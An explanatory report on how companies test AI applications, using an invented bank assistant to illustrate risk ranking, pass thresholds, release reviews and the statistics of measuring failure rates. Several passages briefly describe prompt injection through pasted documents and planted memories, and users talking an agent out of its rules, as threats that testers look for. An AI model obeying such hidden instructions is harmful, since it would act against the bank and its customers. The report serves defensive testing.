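# Responsible AI testing and risk mitigation in industry

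## What responsible AI testing is and who does it

Responsible AI testing is how companies find out whether an AI system gives false answers, treats some groups of people worse than others, produces harmful content, leaks private information, is vulnerable to attack or helps people do things they should not. It starts before a system goes on sale or into use and continues afterwards. The companies that build AI systems do much of the testing themselves. Their customers also test the systems they buy, and consultancies and specialist firms test for a fee.

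Companies use "responsible AI" to mean the principles they profess. Microsoft lists six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. A company can't test a product for "inclusiveness" until it has written down what the product must and must not do, so it has to turn its principles into a list of risks. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a central catalogue of dozens of risks, including security, privacy and "psychosocial" risks. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a psychosocial risk.

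### An illustration: a bank's assistant

An invented bank will serve as an example here and later in the report. The bank has an assistant on its website and in its phone app. When a customer types a question about a fee, a card or a mortgage, a search program finds the relevant passages in the bank's own documents. A large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) writes an answer from those passages. The bank rents the model from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing over the internet. The assistant only answers questions and cannot move money. It holds one million conversations a month, so a mistake that occurs in one of every ten thousand conversations reaches about a hundred customers a month.

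| What testers check for | What a failure could look like in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The assistant quotes last year's overdraft fee. |
| Unfairness | Customers who write in broken English get worse answers to the same questions. |
| Harmful content | A customer in debt mentions suicide and receives a cheerful paragraph about repayment plans. |
| Privacy leaks | An answer includes a name and account number from a complaint letter that someone filed among the help pages. |
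| Security weaknesses | A customer pastes in a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them instead of the bank's. |
| Misuse | A fraudster uses the assistant to draft convincing messages in the bank's style. |

A failure here is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement for the product. Software testers at a bank would recognise the failure in the first row, and they would know the leak and the break-in in a different form. The other three have little to do with whether the program runs correctly.

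### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A conventional banking program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A tester can try to transfer $100 from an account that holds $80, check that the program refuses, and expect the same result tomorrow. Language models are harder to test this way because they learn their behavior from data, many of their tasks have no single correct answer, and the same prompt can produce different responses.

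First, their outputs vary. A model builds its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, so the same question asked twice gets different wording and occasionally a different answer. One correct reply shows that the assistant can get a question right. To find out how often it gets the question wrong, the bank's testers have to ask many times and count the errors.

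The range of possible inputs is also open-ended. A transfer form takes an amount and an account number, and a tester can work through the awkward values. Customers can type anything into a chat box, including three questions at once, a joke, a paragraph of Tagalog or the whole of a letter from a debt collector. An appendix to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists ways that AI risks differ from those of traditional software, including the difficulty of "determining what to test" and of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail.

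Testers also often have no known right answer to mark an output against. NIST calls such an answer "ground truth" and notes that it may be unavailable or may not exist. Suppose a customer of the illustrative bank asks whether to use savings to pay off a loan early. A reply could get every figure right and still fail, because it gives personal financial advice, which the bank has forbidden, or because it leaves out the early repayment charge. Two experienced employees might well disagree about whether a given reply fails.

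In 2023 NIST also described testing standards for AI as underdeveloped, and the tools have improved since. In 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, free software that turns a written description of how an AI system should behave into tests that a company can run repeatedly. Someone still has to write the description, and that requires much of the judgement. Companies also still need ordinary testing to check, for example, that the login works and the search program returns documents.

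### The model and the application

The model is the trained component on its own, before anyone builds it into a product. The application is the whole product that a person uses, made up of the model and its instructions, data sources, filters, tools and interface. The deployer is the organisation that uses an application with its own staff or customers, which in the illustration is the bank.

An application can fail even when its model works correctly. Suppose that in March the illustrative bank raises its fee for an international transfer from $15 to $25. Someone adds the new fee schedule to the assistant's document collection but forgets to remove the old one. In April a customer asks about the fee, the search program returns the old page, and the model writes that a transfer costs $15. The customer pays $25 and complains. A test of the model alone would count the answer as a success,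 because the model accurately reported the passages supplied, as instructed. A better model given only the same page would have produced the same wrong answer, so the fix is to delete the old schedule.

Bank regulators make a similar point that does not depend on language models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* applies similar reasoning to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, gives two reasons why testing the model is necessary but insufficient. An application has to meet the expectations of its setting, and a hospital tolerates far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk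 does. An application also connects the model to existing data and systems, and each connection adds a possible point of failure.

The foundation wants a market for outside testing to grow, so it has some incentive to stress what model tests miss. But NIST made much the same argument in 2023. The company that makes a model and the company that deploys it can see different risks, and a deployer may not realise that its own use carries risks the maker did not anticipate.

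Model tests are still worth doing. If a model invents facts even when given the right passage, every application built on it will have the same fault, and the model's maker can test for it once for all of them. But the maker cannot test a bank's document collection, which it has never seen.

### Three arrangements for testing

The simplest arrangement is for a cloud provider to test the products it sells. At Microsoft, product teams carry out baseline assessments and central teams handle higher-risk cases. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks its products to find failures, ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. More than 450 cases went through a separate review for "sensitive uses", those that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious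 physical or psychological injury, or infringe human rights. A customer cannot tell from these figures how many failures the reviewers caught or missed. A provider that tests its own product has the advantage of being able to look inside it and change it, but it also has an incentive to release it.

Providers also sell testing tools to customers who build applications on their platforms. Microsoft's platform, Foundry, has programs called evaluators that score the behaviour of agents, which are applications that carry out tasks in several steps, using other software as tools. The evaluators check, for example, whether an agent keeps to its task and picks the right tool. The customer does the testing. The illustrative bank's staff would write the questions, decide what counts as a wrong answer and run the tests through the provider's software, so the results would be limited by the questions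 they thought to write.

In practice the roles of provider and customer overlap, because Microsoft's staff also build custom applications for customers. Nearly 30% of Microsoft's sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026 involved this custom work, and about a tenth of those custom cases were in financial services.

The last option is to hire an outside firm. Even Microsoft, with its resources, does this. Over the same year, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Organisations that deploy AI also hire outsiders. In a pilot that the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025, specialist firms tested applications that other organisations had deployed or were about to deploy.

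Companies can hire outside firms to test or audit their AI applications. A tester tries the application and reports what goes wrong, while an auditor compares evidence with a set of criteria and states a conclusion, a service the industry calls assurance. Some companies buy audits because a law or a public pledge obliges them to. In either case, the buyer pays for work that is independent of the people who built the product, but outsiders depend on what others choose to disclose. The Federal Reserve points out that even a bank that has bought a model may not receive the underlying code, data or methodology from the vendor.

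### The NIST framework

Microsoft organises its programme around four functions from NIST's January 2023 framework, a voluntary guide that Congress directed the agency to write. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the functions as govern, map, measure and manage.

- **Govern:** the organisation sets its policies, decides how much risk it will bear and makes particular people responsible.
- **Map:** it establishes what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, and how.
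- **Measure:** it tests and monitors the system for the risks it has mapped, with numbers where it can and with expert judgement where it cannot.
- **Manage:** it ranks the risks, decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and prepares for incidents.

NIST warns users against treating the framework as a checklist. Once an organisation has set up its governance, it may carry out the other functions in any order and should expect to repeat them, testing before deployment and regularly in operation. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation, so two banks could both follow the framework conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same assistant. A vendor's statement that its work is "aligned with NIST" therefore describes its process and is little evidence of how safe the product is. Microsoft adds a central review before release to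 verify that its teams have dealt with the risks. NIST is now revising the 2023 version of the framework.

### From bank models to agents

Much of this practice is older than generative AI. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance to banks on "model risk", defining a model as a quantitative method for turning data into estimates, such as a formula that predicts which borrowers will default. The guidance called on banks to validate these models by examining their design, comparing their predictions with actual outcomes, and monitoring them after they went into use. It also called for "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's current guidance describes as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. Validators of a credit model can eventually check its predictions against whether borrowers repaid, but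 testers of a chatbot often have no such outcome to check against.

Fairness audits came largely from researchers outside the companies. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of 1,270 people to test three companies' products for guessing a person's gender from their face. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A single average would have hidden this gap, and testers have broken results down by group ever since.

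Microsoft, whose software was among the three, first wrote its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019. It revised the Standard in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on applications that remember past conversations, operate a computer or act with little supervision. Testers once dealt mostly with a single model, its training data and one defined use, but an agent may combine several models with outside tools and stored memories. Microsoft's engineers now look for agents that misuse a tool, gain permissions they should not have, or act on false memories that an attacker has planted. The latest Standard, rewritten over the past year, is the first with a separate chapter for deployers.

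Bank supervision has been slower to adapt. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a version that excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover an assistant like the one in the illustration. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced a framework for its bank examiners on November 4, 2026 in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's current term for AI. The OCC (2026) includes customer service among the uses it considers, and suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it fails, regardless of its technical sophistication. By that measure, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

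The framework binds examiners more than banks, but only loosely. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no enforceable requirements, though banks may need to adapt their validation to systems whose outputs vary and whose suppliers keep updating them. If the OCC supervises the illustrative bank, the bank can expect examiners to ask how it tested its assistant, but it will have to draw up the list of tests itself.

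## Deciding what to test and what counts as a pass

A company cannot test an application for every possible fault, so before testing starts it has to decide which faults matter and how many of each it will accept. A team usually begins by describing what the application is for and how people might misuse it. It then lists the people the application could harm, identifies the risks and ranks them. Finally, it turns each serious risk into a requirement that a tester can check and sets a threshold, the worst result that still counts as a pass.

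### Describing the use and the people it could harm

The risks depend on how people will use the application. Microsoft's Copilot Health answers questions about symptoms and health records, and its developers noted that people often leave out important details. A user may ask about a sore calf without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. An answer that is correct for sore calves in general could then be dangerous, and a test of the model's medical knowledge would miss this risk.

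The example bank would write down its assistant's purpose and the misuse it can foresee. Most of this misuse is innocent, such as customers asking whether they should take out a loan when the bank has forbidden the assistant to give advice.

The next step is to list the people the system could harm. *Learn how to assess the risk of AI systems*, by staff at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that some of them are easy to overlook. Microsoft's guide to impact assessments tells teams to invite members with different expertise to discuss the questions. The people at risk may never use the software. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision making Charts* (2025) includes a system that routes emergency services for efficiency and so gives some people less access to safety than others. The bank's list should include the people named in its documents, who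 may not be customers.

### From a taxonomy to a ranked list

Teams start from a taxonomy, a ready-made list of kinds of risk. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a guide for customers who build AI applications, has ten headings: controllability, privacy, security, safety, veracity, robustness, fairness, explainability, transparency and governance. AWS gives the example of a program that writes descriptions of flats for sale. For fairness, the team would ask whether the text is equally welcoming to every group of buyers. For veracity, it would ask whether the text describes features that the flat lacks, and for privacy, whether the text reveals details about the owners.

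Microsoft ties its central catalogue of risks to the severity scale it uses for reported security flaws and harmful content. This makes it easier to match an incident after release with a risk already in the catalogue. Google (2024) reported that a taxonomy of social harms that researchers published in 2023 had informed its risk assessments before launch.

A taxonomy helps only with risks that someone recognises. Suppose the bank's app saves old conversations, and a customer who is planning to leave an abusive partner asks how to open a separate account. The partner, who sometimes borrows the phone, reads the conversation. The bank's test results would show no failure, because every answer was accurate and polite and nobody had written a requirement about shared phones.

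The providers' main answer is to have people look for problems without a predefined list. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes red teaming as a way to "uncover unexpected risk vectors that standard evaluations might miss", and the company's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Microsoft also uses customer complaints, incidents and outside research to update its catalogue. In 2025 it started a programme to examine new capabilities, such as memory, before it had formal policies for them. These measures are sensible, but a red team trying to make the assistant say something terrible would probably not notice the saved conversations either. Somebody who works with victims of domestic abuse might notice them in minutes, so it makes sense to consult such people while the list is still short.

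The team then ranks the risks. AWS suggests rating the likelihood and severity of each harmful event and combining the two ratings in a grid called a risk matrix. It recommends doing this separately for each group of people affected. If several events fall under one heading, the team can use the highest rating for all of them.

In the illustration, the bank rates each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A wrong fee rates 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a score of 8. A callous reply to a customer who mentions suicide rates 2 and 5, for a score of 10. The risk that a fraudster will use the assistant to draft messages scores only 4, because any general chatbot would write the same ones. The bank leaves that risk out of its release tests.

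These scores are guesses made before any testing, and multiplying them can mislead. A trivial daily annoyance (5 times 1) gets the same score as a very unlikely disaster (1 times 5). The size of the service matters too. If one conversation in 50,000 mentions suicide, a member of staff may never have seen such a conversation, but an assistant with a million conversations a month will have about 20 a month.

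### Why "no wrong fees quoted" needs a number

The bank's first draft of a requirement is "no wrong fees quoted". A tester cannot use it, because the result would depend mostly on when the tester stops. If the tester stops after 200 fee questions, an assistant that misquotes one fee in 500 would answer them all correctly about two times in three. If customers ask about fees in 60,000 conversations a month, the same assistant would misquote about 120 of them. If the tester instead keeps asking until something goes wrong, almost any assistant will fail eventually.

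The wording also doesn't define "wrong". An answer might give the transfer fee as "around $25", or give the correct fee but omit the currency conversion charge. The bank has to decide whether each of these counts as wrong.

One way to set the acceptable error rate is to start from how much harm the bank can tolerate. The bank's head of payment products decides that it can tolerate, and refund, 30 misquoted fees a month. Thirty in 60,000 is one in 2,000. Another way is to start from the error rate of the staff who answer the phones, which could give a very different figure. The bank can use either method, but it should write down which one it used. Showing that an error rate is as low as one in 2,000 takes thousands of test questions, for statistical reasons the next section explains.

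This is how the illustrative bank's five risks might look once someone has made them testable:

| Risk | Requirement | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Any fee quoted matches the schedule in force that day, including extra charges | At most 1 wrong answer per 2,000 fee questions | Head of payment products |
| Unfairness | Customers who write in broken English get correct answers as often as others who ask the same questions | Error rate at most 1 percentage point higher | Head of customer service |
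| Harmful content | A customer who mentions suicide gets a crisis number and the offer of a person to talk to | No failures in 1,000 varied test messages | Head of the vulnerable-customers team |
| Privacy leak | No answer contains another person's account details | No leaks in 5,000 attempts to obtain them | Data protection officer |
| Security weakness | The assistant ignores instructions hidden in documents that customers paste in | At most 1 success per 100 attempted attacks | Head of information security |

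Two of the thresholds are zero, but each applies to a stated number of tests, such as "no failures in 1,000 messages". An assistant can meet a threshold like this, and everyone can see how much evidence supports a pass. Each owner is the person who will have to deal with the consequences if the threshold is too loose.

Thresholds can also conflict. An assistant that answers every fee question with "please call us" will never misquote a fee, so the bank must also require it to answer, say, nine out of ten fee questions. Microsoft faced a similar conflict with an image generator, MAI-Image-1. Microsoft's testers found that the model might draw children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. AWS's *Consider trade-offs between release criteria* tells teams to map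 such conflicts and reconsider their thresholds accordingly.

That advice gives the people who want to release the product a lot of discretion. AWS lets builders decide which of its questions are relevant, and calls its guidance "considerations, not recommendations or requirements". It supplies no numbers, and tells readers to expect extra work to find the best metrics for their release criteria. This is reasonable, because no outsider could set a sensible fee threshold for every bank. But a team that has measured one error in 900 two weeks before launch will find it easy to argue for a limit of one in 800, which it would pass.

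As a safeguard, AWS says the team should record the final thresholds, the conflicts it found and its reasons. This record helps later auditors, but it would help more if the team dated and signed the thresholds before seeing any results, and if any later change needed the agreement of someone outside the team.

### Threat modelling for agents

The illustrative bank can accept one successful attack in 100 because its assistant can only talk, but the same threshold would be reckless for an agent that can take actions. Security engineers use threat modelling to work out what an agent could do wrong. They draw the system's parts and connections, and ask at each point what an attacker or an accident could do. Microsoft has adapted the method to agents and run workshops on it for more than 3,000 engineers. Its version covers tools, permissions, memory and agents that interfere with one another.

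Suppose the bank plans a second version of its assistant that can change a customer's address and order a replacement card. The team would begin with these tools. Both actions are routine, but an attacker who gets the assistant to change the address and then order a card receives a working bank card in the post. Testing each tool separately would miss this, so the team has to test sequences of actions.

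The assistant's permissions determine how far the damage from an attack can spread. If the assistant works through one account that can edit any customer's record, a single successful attack could reach all of them. Giving it only the rights of the logged-in customer limits the damage to that customer.

Memory allows an attack to take effect long after it happens. A document that a customer pastes in during March might contain a hidden line saying the customer now wants post sent to another address. The assistant stores this as a fact and acts on it in June. A test that starts afresh with every conversation cannot catch this, so the bank's testers would need to plant false memories in one conversation and look for the effects in later ones.

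Microsoft gives a real case in Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. Reviewers identified four main risks:

- users who talk the agent out of its rules
- instructions hidden in outside content
- harmful output
- inaccuracy

The agent has only its user's permissions. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Microsoft reports that its tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks. It gives no failure rates and does not say what result would have counted as a failure, so a customer cannot judge how demanding the tests were.

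### How Microsoft decides which cases to review

A release gate is a review that an application must pass before people can use it. Microsoft has thousands of products and features and has to decide how much scrutiny each one gets. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software then assigns the requirements that apply. The company has added quality checks to this step because a wrong answer could result in too little scrutiny for a risky product.

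A case goes to the Sensitive Uses team if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or harm human rights. Microsoft gives an example of each: a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare, one that gives safety alerts in a factory, and cameras in public places that could restrict people's right to assemble.

An assistant that quotes fees probably would not affect anyone's life opportunities, though one that decided who gets a mortgage would. The bank's assistant might still need the review because a callous reply to a customer who mentions suicide could cause psychological injury. Microsoft also prohibits any deployment that falls into its category of restricted uses.

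The team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, nearly a quarter of them (450 or more) from July 2025 to June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Microsoft's figure of nearly 2,500 for all generative AI reviews is harder to interpret. The company describes them in one place as pre-release reviews and in another as cases that employees submitted "to receive guidance from experts", so it is unclear how many were reviews that could block a release.

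In its account of its release reviews, Microsoft does not report how many products it refused, delayed or sent back for changes. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether the reviews are strict or approve nearly everything. Even a refusal count could mislead, since a good process might refuse few products because teams fix or drop them before the review. A count of products that changed because of the process would be more informative. Microsoft does report that the teams behind an assistant on its own website halt deployment if results from automated tests for safety and faithfulness to sources fall below a set standard, but it does not say how often this has happened.

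### What Google and Amazon publish

Google is more specific about who decides. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases, while expert risk reviews and several other forums cover applications. Google Cloud (2025) adds that it releases models privately to gather feedback before making them generally available. Google's description of its forums does not include the number of reviews or refusals.

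In *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020), Tracy Frey, then a director at Google Cloud, wrote that reviewers might narrow a product or decide not to proceed with it. A separate group reviewed deals for custom AI well before signing. Frey also defended keeping some decisions private, and argued that no checklist could sort uses into acceptable and unacceptable, because the answer depends on how the technology, the data and the use combine. That is a fair objection to a checklist, but judging each case separately also makes the decisions hard for outsiders to check.

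Amazon's published guidance on release gates is mostly for customers building their own. AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* recommends that when an application misses its thresholds, the people responsible document the limitations and reassess whether "business objectives still support the release". A miss therefore does not automatically block the launch.

Amazon has a firmer rule for its own most capable models, but it covers a narrow set of dangers. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework commits the company to keeping its models from exposing capabilities that could create severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, explains that such frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first identifies a capability that could enable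 extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards, and the second governs whether training or deployment is acceptable. A model could satisfy both thresholds and still make ordinary errors, such as misquoting a bank's fees.

### Who can stop a release

A threshold has little force if someone who wants to launch can overrule the person enforcing it. Microsoft addresses this by giving oversight to senior executives. Its president and chief technology officer jointly lead its Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings and is made up of vice presidents from across the company, including engineering and sales. A dispute can therefore reach people with real authority, though some of them also run the businesses that want the release. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. In its account of the release process, Microsoft does not specify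 whose decision stands if a reviewer and a product executive disagree.

Google states in an undated summary of its review process that reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, but that a council of senior executives decides when the question affects several products. The decision can serve as a precedent for later cases.

In the illustration, the bank's assistant meets four of its five thresholds a week before launch. It misses the fairness threshold because customers who write in broken English get wrong answers 3 percentage points more often than others, and the limit is 1. The head of digital banking, who promised the board a launch this quarter, points out that the assistant is still faster than the phone line. If that executive also signs the release form, the assistant will probably launch on time. The bank would do better to have its chief risk officer sign the form, since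 that officer does not report to the head of digital banking and can insist on a delay, a change to the product or a written decision to accept the remaining risk.

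## Measuring how often a system fails

A failure rate is the share of a given kind of interaction in which an application fails. To measure one, a team collects test inputs, runs them through the application, judges each output and divides the number of failures by the total. The team must then estimate how far the true rate could be from the measured one. In the illustration, the bank wants to know whether its assistant meets the threshold of at most one wrong answer in 2,000 questions about fees.

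### Building and running a test set

A test set is a fixed collection of inputs with a rule for judging the outputs. The bank can take inputs from years of real questions to its phone line, although people speak to a clerk differently from how they type to a machine. Staff can add questions about cases that worry them, and a language model can write thousands more in an afternoon.

Cloud providers sell tools for generating test inputs. Google's evaluation service writes test cases from an agent's instructions and its list of tools. It can also simulate a customer, using a model to generate the customer's side of the conversation from a persona and a short plan that the tester supplies. Another tool simulates the systems the agent calls, so a tester can see what happens when a database is slow or returns an error.

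The measured failure rate depends on the mix of questions in the test set. Suppose the bank's assistant fails on 1% of plain questions and 20% of hard ones, such as messages that ask three things at once. If half the test set is hard, the measured failure rate is 10.5%. If only 5% of customers' questions are hard, customers would see a rate of just under 2%. Adding hard questions is sensible because they expose more failures, but the bank must then weight the results by real traffic before it compares them with its threshold. The success rate of deliberate attacks is even harder to interpret, since it depends on the attacker's skill and persistence.

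Testers should run the whole application, with the documents and filters that customers will get, and ask each question several times. Ten questions that always fail and 20 that fail half the time both produce about ten failures in a single run, but repeating the questions tells them apart. A question that always fails suggests a bad document, while one that fails half the time suggests that the model is guessing.

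### Grading the answers

For a simple fee question, a short program can check whether the answer contains the right number. But it will misjudge answers like "around $25", and checking most of the bank's other requirements takes more judgement. People can do this, but at two minutes per answer, they would need 200 hours to check 6,000 answers.

Companies often grade a system's answers automatically, usually with a second language model. This model receives the question, the answer and written criteria, and returns a verdict with a reason. Amazon's platform, Bedrock, lets customers grade answers with fixed programs, a language model, or human reviewers, who may be the customer's own staff or a team that Amazon hires.

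One of the main automated checks for an assistant that answers from documents is groundedness, or whether the documents support the answer. The grader splits the answer into sentences or smaller claims and compares each with the passages the search program found. The version in Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of a source.

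Suppose the bank's assistant writes: "An international transfer costs $15. It arrives within two working days. Can I help with anything else?" The passage it worked from gives the $15 fee but doesn't mention timing. The grader marks the first sentence as supported and the second as unsupported, and the third needs no source. The answer fails because of the second sentence.

But the passage came from the old fee schedule, and a transfer now costs $25. The groundedness check passed the wrong fee and flagged a delivery time that may well be right. To catch the wrong fee, a grader needs a reference answer from someone who has read the current schedule. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* describes a correctness metric that takes such an answer into account.

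Groundedness also does not measure omissions. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* distinguishes groundedness from completeness, which measures whether the response covers everything in the reference answer. A reply that gives the correct transfer fee but leaves out the currency conversion charge could be grounded but incomplete.

The providers score groundedness in different ways:

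| Provider and metric | Result for one answer |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Groundedness | A score from 1 to 5, with 3 or more as the default pass |
| Microsoft, Groundedness Pro | True or false, under a stricter definition |
| AWS, Faithfulness | A score for whether the answer adds information missing from the prompt |
| Google Cloud, Grounding | 0 if any sentence is unsupported or contradictory, otherwise 1 |
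| Google Cloud, Hallucination (for agents) | The share of sentences that have support or need none |

An answer with nine supported sentences and one sentence containing an invented fee would score 0 on Google Cloud's grounding metric and 0.9 on its hallucination metric. A supplier's claim that its assistant is "95% grounded" is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also names the metric and the pass mark.

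The metrics also change between versions. In the first version of Google Cloud's safety metric, a score of 1 meant an answer was safe, but in the third version it means the answer broke at least one policy. Customers get the latest version unless they choose an older one, so a team that built a dashboard around the first version could read its results backwards. Google Cloud has also replaced the model behind most of these graders, which could change a measured failure rate even if the application stayed the same.

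### What a clean result proves

Suppose the bank asks 300 independent questions and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of at least one failure would be above 95%.

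If the bank's system handles a million conversations a month, 300 tests without a failure are still compatible with up to 10,000 failures a month, though the real number may be far smaller. To lower that limit to 100 failures a month, or one in 10,000 conversations, the bank would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

To show that the system meets the fee threshold of one failure in 2,000, the bank needs about 6,000 tests with no failures. With one failure it needs about 9,500 tests, and with two, about 12,600. The bank should fix the number of tests in advance so that nobody can stop testing when the results happen to look good.

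The same number of tests can be enough for one risk and too few for another. The bank requires no failures in 1,000 test messages that mention suicide, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%. It expects about 20 such messages a month, or 240 a year, so that limit allows less than one bad reply a year. For the 60,000 fee questions a month, 0.3% would mean 180 wrong answers a month. Both calculations assume that the test messages resemble what customers write.

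When testing finds failures, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the measured rate. Twelve failures in 400 tests give a measured rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many tests.

### When 300 tests are really 30

The rule of three requires independent tests, and generated test sets often break this condition. Suppose a language model wrote the bank's 300 questions by rewording 30 originals in ten ways each. The assistant will probably get all ten versions of the transfer fee question right if it finds the right page, and all ten wrong if it finds the old one. At worst the bank has 30 independent tests, so its upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

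Survey statisticians have a formula for cases in between:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of tests, *m* is the number of wordings per question, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results are within each question, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 tests, ten wordings and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample is about 55 and the upper limit is about 5.5%. ρ can't be estimated from a run with no failures, so it is cautious to count each original question once. Asking the same question ten times in the same words raises the same problem.

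*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with this kind of dependence in a much larger sample, 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments on only 82 scientific papers. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew whole papers at random, with all their pairs, instead of treating each pair as separate evidence.

The bank can partly avoid this problem because its list of fees is finite. If the schedule contains 80 fees, the testers can ask about all 80 rather than a sample, though they will still have to generalise from a sample of question wordings.

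### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Automated graders miss some failures and flag some good answers. If the bank knows how often its grader makes each mistake, it can correct the measured rate. The correction uses four quantities:

- *p* is the true failure rate, which the bank wants to know.
- *q* is the share of answers that the grader flags as failures.
- *Se*, the grader's sensitivity, is the share of real failures that it flags.
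- *Sp*, its specificity, is the share of good answers that it passes.

The flagged answers consist of real failures that the grader caught and good answers that it wrongly flagged, so *q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

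In the illustration, the grader flags 120 of 2,000 answers, so *q* is 6%. To measure the grader's errors, staff gave it 100 answers they knew were wrong, of which it flagged 80, and 1,000 they knew were right, of which it passed 970. *Se* is therefore 0.80 and *Sp* is 0.97, so *p* is 0.03 divided by 0.77, or about 3.9%. About 58 of the 120 flagged answers were probably false alarms, and the grader probably missed about 16 real failures.

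The corrected figure is itself uncertain because the bank only estimated *Se* and *Sp*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that accounts for this. (In the paper, a correct answer is the "positive" result, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped.) The method gives the bank a range of about 2.0% to 5.9%. If the bank had ignored the grader's errors, it would have reported 5.0% to 7.1%, which excludes the corrected figure. If staff had checked the grader on only 200 right answers instead of 1,000, the corrected range would have been zero to 6.9%.

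The correction works badly when failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a case in which 0.1% of items break a policy and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of the flagged items are false alarms. The bank's fee threshold is 0.05% and its grader wrongly flags 3% of good answers. At that threshold, false alarms would far outnumber real failures.

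Staff would do better to read every answer the grader flags. With 7,500 questions, that might include about 225 false alarms. If they find no real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 / (0.80 × 7,500), or one in 2,000. The extra 1,500 tests make up for the failures the grader would miss.

A grader's error rates can also depend on which model's answers it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality by *J* = *Se* + *Sp* − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On a set of biology questions, the same grader had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models in a comparison, the wrong model came out as more accurate, with high confidence, after correction. A company that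 replaces the model in its application should therefore check its grader again.

### How well graders agree with people

Developers often defend their automated graders by reporting how often the graders agree with people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI models, six people labelled 90 responses, two per response. The grader agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three language models to check whether sources supported an AI system's claims, which is close to a groundedness check. The models agreed with one human annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%.

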